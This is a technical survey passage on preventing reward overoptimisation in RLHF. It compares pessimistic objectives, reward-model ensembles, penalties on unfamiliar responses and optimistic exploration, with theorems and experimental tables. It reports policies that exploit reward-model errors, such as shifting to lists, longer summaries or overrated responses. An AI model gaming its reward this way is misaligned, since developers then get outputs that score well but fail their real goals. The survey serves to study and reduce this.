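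Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the policy with the highest *worst-case* value over reward functions, where those that fit the data poorly count for less. The gap in true reward between this policy and the comparison policy falls as 1/√n, multiplied by the square of a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy. The loss above instead finds the reward function whose best policy has the lowest value, then outputs that policy. The two procedures agree if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Linear rewards form a convex class, but neural networks generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs need not be the output of any single network of the same size.

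Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. In the four-response example, the best policy for each of the two candidate reward functions has the same value under that function, so the extra term can't distinguish between the two functions at any α. The learner may then choose the wrong one and do exactly as badly as plain DPO.

The cautious learner would have avoided this failure if its class had also included the average of the two functions. This average scores the safe, good and bad responses at 0.5 each and fits the data just as well. At β = 0.05, its best policy has a penalised value of 0.47, compared with 0.74 for either original, so the cautious learner would choose the average. The resulting policy gives the safe response 98% of the time and earns about 0.50, instead of 0.002. A class of two functions is an extreme case, and a large network may be flexible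 enough to come close to such averages. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that the loss fails on real models. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues improved on DPO with two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, and Cen and colleagues did so on multiple-choice science questions.

Cen and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear rewards that avoids the convexity problem, but it includes a term for how well the data cover the learned policy, so single-policy coverage is not quite enough.

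### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

The supervised term relies on the Gibbs formula, and so on a KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a reward model that is already pessimistic makes the KL penalty a second, unnecessary layer of caution. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), removes the penalty and trains the reward model against best-of-n sampling. It looks for the reward function that minimises

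E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r] + λ L(r),

where the first average is over the responses that best-of-n selects using r itself, and λ sets how much the fit to the comparisons counts.

Adversarial training is often unstable because each side must keep adapting to the other. Best-of-n avoids this because its policy needs no training. Selecting the sample with the highest r already gives the highest average r of any policy that selects from the same n samples. PET starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step it draws 64 responses per prompt, finds the one that the current model scores highest, and adjusts the weights to lower that score relative to a reference response while still predicting the recorded choices. Unsupported high scores are easy to lower, but those supported by the comparisons are hard to lower without raising the loss.

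Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on both kinds of reward model, using one-billion-parameter Pythia models and the TL;DR task. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the policies' summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
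| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a nearly useless policy and the pessimistic one the best policy in the table. Restoring the penalty made that policy worse, so a large KL divergence does not by itself indicate overoptimisation. The gain over standard practice is small, though, at 40.8% against 40.2%, with no error margins given. On the same task, DPO reached 38.8%, χPO 39.2% and DPO with a supervised term 34.0%. PET did better on film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment and the judge also supplied the training labels. Its policy scored 98.3%, against 95.0% for DPO, the next best method.

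The theorem behind PET does not explain the result obtained without a penalty. It compares the learned best-of-n policy only with other best-of-n policies, and assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. Selecting from 64 samples can't multiply any response's probability by more than 64, so such a policy has a KL divergence of at most log 64 ≈ 4.2 from the policy it samples from. The PPO policy ended with a KL divergence of 114. Responses typical of that policy would almost never appear among 64 samples, and PET never lowered their scores directly. PET's success depends on the network generalizing the lower scores to responses it did not see during fine-tuning, which no theorem guarantees.

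### Comparisons that came from other models

χPO judges how well the data cover a response by its probability under the reference policy. That makes sense only if the compared responses came from that policy. Often they didn't. The responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and developers can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 gives to its answers.

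*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the danger with an example of three responses. The data policy gives the best response 93% of the time, so its quality is well known. The reference policy gives it 0.025% of the time and puts nearly all its weight on a worse one. χPO treats the best response as uncertain and fails to choose it. According to the formula for χPO's policy, at the paper's setting of β = 0.001, the policy would give the best response only about 12% of the time even if every learned reward were exactly right. DPO also fails, but because it can overrate one of the two rarely compared responses. When the reference and data policies are the same, χPO works and beats DPO.

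PEPO (pessimistic ensemble based preference optimisation) infers uncertainty from disagreement between policies. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a version of the DPO loss that implies slightly smaller reward gaps. Each policy's log-ratio to the reference, multiplied by β, is an independent estimate of the reward. PEPO takes the lowest estimate for each response and outputs the corresponding Gibbs policy. Equivalently, it takes the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives each response, after correcting for each prompt's baseline, and then normalises.

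Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Ignoring the baseline correction, the minima are 50%, 10% and 10%, which normalise to 71%, 14% and 14%. The second policy's 40% for C has almost no effect, because the first policy gives C only 10%.

If each policy's estimate has at least a one-in-four chance of being low enough, the chance that all L are too high is at most 0.75^L, which falls from 32% with four policies to 0.004% with 35. But a larger L also leaves each policy fewer comparisons to learn from, so Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest L that still ensures pessimism. Their theorem sets L at about 3.5 log(SA²/δ) for S prompts, A responses per prompt and a failure probability of δ, which gives 35 when S = A = 10 and δ = 0.05.

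With this L, the gap in penalised value is, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the reward range, at most the smaller of

√(C* SA²/n) and C*_∞ SA²/(βn).

Here C* is the average ratio of the comparison policy to the *data* policy, and C*_∞ is the largest. The learner doesn't need to know either coefficient or the data policy. As with KL-PCB for unrelated rewards, a strong penalty gives the faster 1/n rate, but the bound's dependence on the number of responses makes it useless for a language model.

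In practice, training PEPO takes few extra resources, because its members share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters that add 0.5% to 1.5% to the number of weights. Generating text is harder, because normalising over all possible responses is infeasible. The exact method instead draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. As training went on, the members agreed less and the acceptance rate fell towards zero. Answering and scoring a set of 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. Barla and colleagues mostly used an approximation that takes the lowest probability any member gives each token, which cut the time to 1.25 hours.

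They trained on UltraFeedback and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare each trained model with its starting point on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes and then dropped sharply. PEPO's levelled off, with two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter one. At each method's best pass, the win rates were:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised term |
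|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

The margins of error reflect variation between prompts. All experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The number of members in PEPO could also vary from two to four, while each rival ran with one published or fixed setting. The theorem requires far more than two or three members, so the results are better evidence for the idea of taking a minimum than for the guarantee. PEPO also outputs a rule for combining several policies instead of a single model, so developers can't easily train the result further.

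### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Source of caution | Main assumptions | Value that the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Penalty on the coverage coefficient | Comparisons come from the reference policy; implied rewards are bounded | True reward |
| DPO plus supervised term | Reward function with the lowest best value | Convex class of rewards; the data cover the baseline policy | True reward (Liu) or penalised value (Cen) |
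| PET | Reward model trained against best-of-n | The competitor is also a best-of-n policy | True reward |
| PEPO | Lowest of several independent estimates | Finitely many prompts and responses, with unrelated rewards | Penalised value |

χPO is the safest choice on paper when developers sampled the compared responses from the model they are about to train. With a public dataset of other models' answers, its guarantee no longer applies, and the supervised term has a similar problem unless the baseline consists of responses from the dataset. PEPO covers that case only for small, finite problems. Barla and colleagues list a DPO-like method that works for general policy classes without knowledge of the data policy as an open problem.

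## Does penalising uncertainty work on language models?

Most of the methods in the last section avoid measuring uncertainty. Other researchers do measure it, usually by training several reward models on the same comparisons and lowering the scores of responses on which the models disagree. This often produces better policies than a single reward model does. However, much of the improvement comes from averaging the models, and disagreement can't be used to detect mistakes that all the models make.

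### Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

The standard way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of K reward models that usually differ only in their random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training comparisons. The models fit the data about equally well but can extrapolate differently, so the standard deviation of their scores gives a rough error bar for each response.

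Training and running K complete models is expensive. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared four cheaper designs.

| Design | What differs between the scores | Uncertainty of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | Small networks, each turning the same model's features into a score | Standard deviation of the scores |
| Several adapters | Small sets of extra weights throughout the language model | Standard deviation of the scores |
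| Dropout | Which inputs to a DPO policy's last layer are randomly switched off | Standard deviation of the implied rewards |
| Bayesian last layer | Nothing, as there is one linear head with a normal distribution over its weights | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) |

In the last row, z is the response's feature vector and H measures how much information the comparisons give about each direction in feature space. As *RewardUQ* computes it, H is the matrix M from Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid. The Bayesian last layer therefore applies the pessimistic method for linear rewards to the features of a trained network.

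Ensemble members also need a common baseline. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a prompt's rewards, so one member may score two responses 0.8 and 0.5 while another scores them 0.3 and 0. Both make the same prediction about the comparison, but their scores for each response differ by 0.5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every member towards the same level. *RewardUQ* does the same for its heads and adapters.

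An error bar for pessimism should measure lack of knowledge, not disagreement among raters. If 1,000 people compare two answers and split evenly, the estimated gap in reward is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.06. More data would hardly change that estimate, even though the next person is equally likely to choose either answer. If nobody has compared the answers, a reward model may also predict a 50% chance for each, although the true gap could be large. The predicted probability can't serve as the error bar because it is the same in both cases. Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response, but that variance captures noise in people's judgements. Subtracting it would penalise answers that divide opinion, however many people had judged them.

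### From several scores to one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the members' scores r₁, …, r_K:

- the mean, μ;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ².

The mean is not pessimistic, because one member with a very high score can raise it. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it ignores the other scores. The variance rule is between the two and requires choosing λ.

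Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score probability 1/K. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

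r̃ = min_Q {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is the Gibbs calculation again with the sign of the reward reversed, so the worst Q is proportional to p exp(−r/β). When β is very large, the KL penalty keeps Q close to p, and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, Q moves entirely onto the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. If p is normal, the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so the KL coefficient gives the variance rule a natural default of λ = 1/(2β) without tuning.

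The Gibbs policy of member i multiplies the reference probability by exp(r_i/β) before normalising. A policy trained on the mean score uses the geometric mean of these K factors instead, and one trained on r̃ uses their harmonic mean, which is mostly determined by the smallest factors.

If eight of ten ensemble members score a response 0.9 and the other two score it 0.1, the mean is 0.74 and the variance is 0.1024.

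| β | Exact rule, r̃ | Variance rule, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | −4.38 |

Below β = 0.08, the variance rule gives the response a lower score than any member does, which can reverse a unanimous ranking. If all ten members score a second response 0.05, the variance rule at β = 0.05 ranks it above the first, although every member scores the first higher. The exact rule can't do this, because r̃ rises whenever every member's score does. The variance rule fails here because the scores form two separate groups, which a normal distribution fits poorly.

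Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because, they argue, a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution. But a few scores also give a poor estimate of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by 71%. At β = 0.05, the default λ is 10, so a true variance of 0.01 should lower the score by 0.1, but the estimated penalty is typically off by 0.07.

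The derivation also doesn't establish that a learner should be pessimistic. A Bayesian argument in the same paper gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises uncertain scores. A learner that wants the highest average value over the plausible rewards should use the mean, because the penalised objective is linear in the reward. A learner needs another reason to be pessimistic, such as wanting protection from the worst case or distrusting p. Hahami and colleagues also note that the adversary's β need not equal the policy's, but they set the two equal for simplicity. They ran no experiments. In earlier PPO runs with β as low as 0.01, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, where Hahami and colleagues' default would be 50.

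### Ensembles in training

Coste and colleagues used the "gold" set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using either best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt or 3,000 steps of PPO.

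In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but the mean did so only with clean labels.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

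The members' disagreement during PPO helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved towards responses that some members overrated. Using five members instead of four made little difference to the results.

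Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the pretraining seed, which Coste and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less in most cases. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

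Summaries chosen by best-of-n selection with 3-billion-parameter reward models had the following win rates against the starting policy's own outputs, as scored by a larger reward model.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

All three figures come from the plain reward or mean, with no penalty for disagreement. The aggregation rules generally differed little. The mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the summary task. Together with Coste and colleagues' results, this suggests that penalising disagreement helps when individual reward models are small or their labels are noisy. With better ones, averaging provides most of the benefit, and the diversity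 of the ensemble's members matters more than the aggregation rule.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies departed from both the reference policy and the preference data after reinforcement learning, even with ensembles. On the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false statements easier to avoid. Training against individual members produced similar shifts, so neither averaging nor penalising disagreement would have removed them.

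*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the error that ensemble members share from the error that is independent across them. Member j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all J members and each u_j is independent. The variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and the average disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. Adding members therefore shrinks only the independent part of the error, which is also the only part that disagreement measures.

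Suppose both parts of the error are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a learner picks the highest-scoring of 512 responses. By Afrin and Shihab's bound, the score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most 0.50 on average with one member, 0.39 with five and 0.35 with infinitely many. No statistic computed from the members' scores can be used to detect the remaining error, because if each response's true quality were higher by some amount h and every member's error lower by h, all the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the error. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They build the reward from a few non-negative factors to suppress biases such as a preference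 for length, and report less overoptimisation.

### What a simulated judge can test

A gold reward model is an easy source of outside information. Researchers can use it to score every response the policy gives, track the true reward throughout training, and repeat the experiment with more data or more noise. Gold models are therefore well suited to studying errors caused by too few comparisons or too small a proxy.

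Experiments that treat a gold score as the truth can't reveal a bias in human judgement. The noise that Coste and colleagues added is also unusually harmless. If one response beats another with probability p, flipping a quarter of the labels at random changes that probability to 0.25 + 0.5p, which is above one half exactly when p is. With enough data, the flips therefore don't change which response ranks higher, but a bias that real judges share would not average out.

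A stronger model is not always an independent judge either. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, they found more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The larger reward model had overestimated the policies' quality.

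Random errors in the judge cause the opposite problem. Estimating each member's error by subtracting one judge's score puts that judge's noise into every estimate, where it looks like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges can correct this if their noise is independent, because the covariance between the errors estimated with one judge and those estimated with the other then contains no noise term. Two similar language models are unlikely to meet this condition, so the paper suggests pairing a model with an exact checker where one exists.

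### Is disagreement high where the reward is wrong?

Pessimism with ensembles works only if disagreement among the members predicts error, at least for responses that an optimised policy might give. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2022 study of language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relation between disagreement and error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this explanation.

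*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much diversity an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training. The models predict the next token of a text, so the results bear on reward models only indirectly. The paper divides a model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which combining the ensemble's predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. The visible part is about 63% smaller when members branch from a common run halfway through training than when they are trained independently, and extrapolating the paper's formula to branching for only the last tenth gives a reduction of 82%. Training only adapters after the split, rather than all the weights, made the visible part a further two to four times smaller.

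Nearly all reward ensembles branch very late by this standard, since their members share all of pretraining and differ only in a short fine-tuning run. Their disagreement is therefore likely to understate their error. Adding a training term that rewarded diversity increased the disagreement between members, but it also made the individual models worse, which cancelled most of the gain.

For pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part of the error by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Larger models disagree less, but their disagreement captures a larger share of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that, among larger models, disagreement identified contexts with poor predictions better than a single model's own spread of probabilities did. This supports the central assumption for independently trained models, although they measured "poor"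 by distance from another language model. The size of the visible share also depends on an estimate of how predictable text can be.

*RewardUQ* tests reward models directly. The models were trained on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, then tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. For the two model sizes examined in detail, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The low error for the bounds doesn't show that they are narrow enough to be informative, because the measure counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, and a range of 0% to 100% would have no error.

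For this reason, *RewardUQ* also ranks the designs by how often they are confident and right, with a deduction for being confident and wrong. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but using several heads worked better after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of design. Designs that rely on fixed features improved greatly when those features came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With features from a general language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Larger models tended to be overconfident, which limited the gains from size.

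These tests use responses chosen without the reward model. Training against the reward model selects the responses it scores highest, including rare ones whose error bars are too small. Bounds that hold for 99% of benchmark responses offer little protection if the policy learns to give the other 1%. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

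### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A penalty can instead grow as a response becomes less like familiar ones, even if every reward model agrees. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures a response's distance in feature space from the fine-tuned model's usual responses, and connects this penalty to pessimism for linear rewards. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, base the penalty on prediction error.

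The method trains a small network to reproduce the output of an inner layer of the reward model, using the language model's own responses to training questions. The network is accurate on similar responses but inaccurate on unusual ones. The method multiplies the network's squared error by λ and subtracts this penalty from the reward. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest penalised reward.

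Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per question with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so they didn't need a simulated judge. They trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

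| Test questions | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Subtracting the penalty helped on all three datasets. On GSM8K, it prevented most of the fall in accuracy at large N. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by reward alone greatly reduced accuracy, and the penalty recovered about half of the loss.

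The results in the middle column suggest a different explanation from the theory of pessimism. "Penalty alone" ignores the reward and selects the most typical response. With 512 responses per GSM8K question, it scored within a point of the full method, and outside that domain it scored higher. On BigBench-Hard, a reliable error bar should have been large enough to outweigh the reward model's bad preferences, but this one was not. Typical responses also tend to follow the required answer format. In one of the paper's examples, subtracting the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the format from first out of 1,000 in the reward model's ranking to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

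The penalty's effect also depended on its weight and on the design of the predictor. At N = 512 on GSM8K, weights between 0.6 and 0.8 gave an accuracy of 80% to 81%, but a weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5%. When the predictor had to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's, accuracy never exceeded 75% at the same N. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but selected worse responses, because they were also accurate on unusual responses. There is no theory for choosing the predictor's size.

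Penalising unfamiliar responses has another limit, which Eisenstein and colleagues' lists illustrate. A list is an ordinary response, so the penalty would hardly affect it. The problem was that the policy gave lists half the time. A KL penalty does apply to a change in how often the policy gives lists, but if the reference gives them 8% of the time, a policy that gives them 50% of the time incurs a penalty of only about 0.61β. At β = 0.05 that is 0.03, so even a small shared preference for lists would outweigh it.

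## Why might a model that collects its own comparisons need to seek out uncertain responses?

With a fixed dataset, a cautious learner gives up only those good responses that the data could not have confirmed anyway. A learner that collects its own data can lose more, because its current responses determine what it learns next. If the reward model underrates a response, the policy stops giving it, so raters stop seeing it and no new label reveals the mistake.

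Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates because the policy gives overrated responses more often. Suppose raters score each response the policy gives, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. A's true reward is 0.3 higher than B's, but a few unlucky scores have led the reward model to rate it 0.3 lower. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy still gives A 43% of the time, so new scores soon correct the estimate. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 5% of the time, and at β = 0.02 about once in three million responses. If the reward model had overrated A instead, the policy would give it constantly, and new scores would correct the error within a few rounds.

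### A better response that the learner never tries

Xie and colleagues prove that this can stall online DPO, a standard method, for a very long time. Online DPO minimises the DPO loss again after each new comparison between two of the current policy's responses. Their example has one prompt with two responses. The better response has reward 1, and the reference policy gives it with probability exp(−1/(8β)). The other has reward 1/2. The learner chooses between two candidate policies, the reference and the optimal policy π*, which almost always gives the better response.

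Training starts from the reference, so both responses in the first pair are very likely to be the worse one. A comparison between two copies of the same response carries no information, and the DPO loss is log 2 for both candidates. The learner can therefore keep the reference policy, and the next round is the same. The theorem shows that, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum in penalised value for up to

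½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. The actual gap in the example is about 3/8 when β is small.

| β | Reference probability of the better response | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000001% | 36 billion |

The chance of seeing only the worse response for that long is about 37%. The result also depends on how the learner breaks ties, since a learner that chose π* when the candidates fitted equally well would succeed after one round. The example is a problem only at small β, consistent with the earlier guarantees for greedy sampling.

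A small β matters most to developers who want responses that the starting model rarely gives. Xie and colleagues have in mind tasks such as writing proofs and programs, where a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to produce. Raters can reward a new proof only if the model generates it.

### Adding the error bar instead of subtracting it

Pessimism subtracts an error bar b from the reward estimate r̂. Optimism adds it, so that r_high = r̂ + b is at least the true reward r* for every response, with high probability. Let π̂ be the Gibbs policy of r_high. The two-term bound on its gap to a comparison policy π becomes

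J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r_high] + E_π̂[r_high − r*] ≤ 2 E_π̂[b].

The underestimate on the comparison policy's responses is at most zero, so it can be dropped. That leaves the overestimate on the learned policy's own responses, which raters will label next. If the high score was right, the policy has found a good response; otherwise, the new labels narrow the error bar and the score falls. Like pessimism, optimism doesn't correct the raters' own biases.

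*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in the algorithm KL-UCB (KL-regularised upper confidence bound), which repeats four steps.

1. Take a prompt and draw one response from the current policy.
2. Observe a noisy score for that response.
3. Fit r̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
4. Add the error bar to r̂ and take the Gibbs policy of the result.

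The error bar is b = min(1, cU), where c² is of order log(NT/δ) for N candidate reward functions, T rounds and a failure probability of δ. The uncertainty U of a response comes from pairs of candidates, R₁ and R₂:

U(x, y)² = max (R₁(x, y) − R₂(x, y))² / [λ + Σ (R₁(x_i, y_i) − R₂(x_i, y_i))²].

The sum runs over past observations, λ is a small positive constant, and the candidates must fit the past scores well. U is large if two such candidates agree on all past observations but differ on the new response.

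The KL penalty again makes the gap depend on the squared error. Let Δ = r_high − r*, which is now zero or positive everywhere. As the policy moves along the path of Gibbs policies from π* to π̂, the most overrated responses gain probability, so the average of Δ² rises and is largest at π̂. Hence

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) E_π̂[Δ²] ≤ (2/β) E_π̂[b²].

Under pessimism, the same argument gave a bound that depends on errors on π*'s responses, so a fixed dataset has to cover those responses. Here the bound depends on errors on π̂'s responses, which the learner can cover by sampling from π̂.

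### Counting surprises

To bound the regret, we have to add up b² over all rounds. The eluder dimension limits this sum. It is the largest total of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T responses, so it measures how often a new response can still be uncertain given the data from all earlier ones. An unfamiliar response can add as much as 1, but a response adds almost nothing if past data already determine its reward.

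Suppose there are ten responses with unrelated rewards between 0 and 1, and λ = 1. The first observation of a response adds 1 to the total, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The total can't exceed 52 after 1,000 rounds or 75 after 10,000. For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, however many responses there are.

Write d_E for the eluder dimension. The regret of KL-UCB is then of order

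(1/β) × d_E × log(NT/δ).

If d_E grows only logarithmically, the average gap per round falls almost as fast as 1/T. Earlier analyses used the bound 2 E_π̂[b] and obtained regret of order √T. KL-UCB needs about d_E log N/(βε) observations to reach a gap of ε, with no condition on how well the reference covers good responses. The two-stage method from 2024 depends on ε similarly but needs such a condition.

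The improvement appears only in long runs. If we write S for c²d_E and ignore its slow growth, the two regret bounds are 2S/β and 2√(ST). The first is smaller only when T exceeds S/β². With S = 500, that threshold is 50,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and five million at β = 0.01.

A small eluder dimension is also a demanding assumption for neural networks. If a class of reward functions is flexible enough to change any one response's score without changing the others, the scores of earlier responses rarely help predict the score of a new one. The eluder dimension is then about as large as the number of possible responses, or the number of rounds if that is smaller. Wang and colleagues prove a polylogarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling that does not explicitly depend on the eluder dimension.

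Zhao and colleagues' theorem for KL-UCB assumes that raters give scores. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the method to comparisons, in which raters compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. U now measures how much candidates disagree about the *difference* in reward between two responses. The bonus for a response is its average uncertainty relative to the current policy's responses. With a KL penalty, the regret bound has the same form as for scores.

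Computing U requires searching over pairs of reward functions in every round, which takes a lot of compute for all but simple models. The same paper therefore proposes a method without a bonus. Under a KL penalty, it draws both responses from the current Gibbs policy a little less than half the time. Otherwise, it draws one response from a version of that policy tilted towards high learned rewards and one from a version tilted towards low ones. The gap falls as 1/T, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't bound how long the method might take to find a rare response.

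### A separate policy for exploring

The two responses in a comparison can serve different purposes. Xiong and colleagues use a main policy, which should perform well, and an "enhancer", which only has to make the comparisons informative. The main policy is the Gibbs policy of the reward estimate, with no bonus. The guarantee doesn't count the enhancer's performance.

The enhancer maximises its uncertainty relative to the main policy. For linear rewards, this uncertainty is c√(aᵀM⁻¹a), where a is now the difference between the two policies' average features and M is the matrix of compared feature differences from the pessimistic methods. There is one restriction:

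β KL(enhancer ‖ main policy) ≤ c√(aᵀM⁻¹a).

The enhancer may move away from the main policy only as far as the information is worth it.

With high probability, π* satisfies this restriction. Its true value is at least as high as the main policy's, so the exact formula for the gap implies that β KL(π* ‖ main policy) is at most the reward error on the difference between the two policies. That error is at most their uncertainty. The same uncertainty bounds the main policy's gap. The enhancer has the largest uncertainty relative to the main policy of any policy that satisfies the restriction, so the main policy's gap is at most the enhancer's uncertainty. Comparing responses from the main policy and the enhancer reduces this uncertainty.

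Xiong and colleagues prove that a main policy from one of the rounds comes within ε of the best penalised value after about d²/ε² comparisons, without an initial dataset that covers good responses. This takes about d rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, with d/ε² comparisons in each. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means about 36 rounds of 1,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The analysis doesn't exploit the squared error, so its bound grows faster than KL-UCB's as ε shrinks. If an existing dataset covers π* well, they recommend drawing the second response from the reference policy instead.

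The uncertainty has no closed form for a neural network, so developers use substitutes for the enhancer. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of models saved at different training steps and Meta's use of different sampling temperatures for Llama 2. Another substitute is best-of-n sampling from the main policy, which keeps the KL divergence to at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. All three make the two responses differ without measuring where the reward model is uncertain.

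### Optimism as one extra term in DPO

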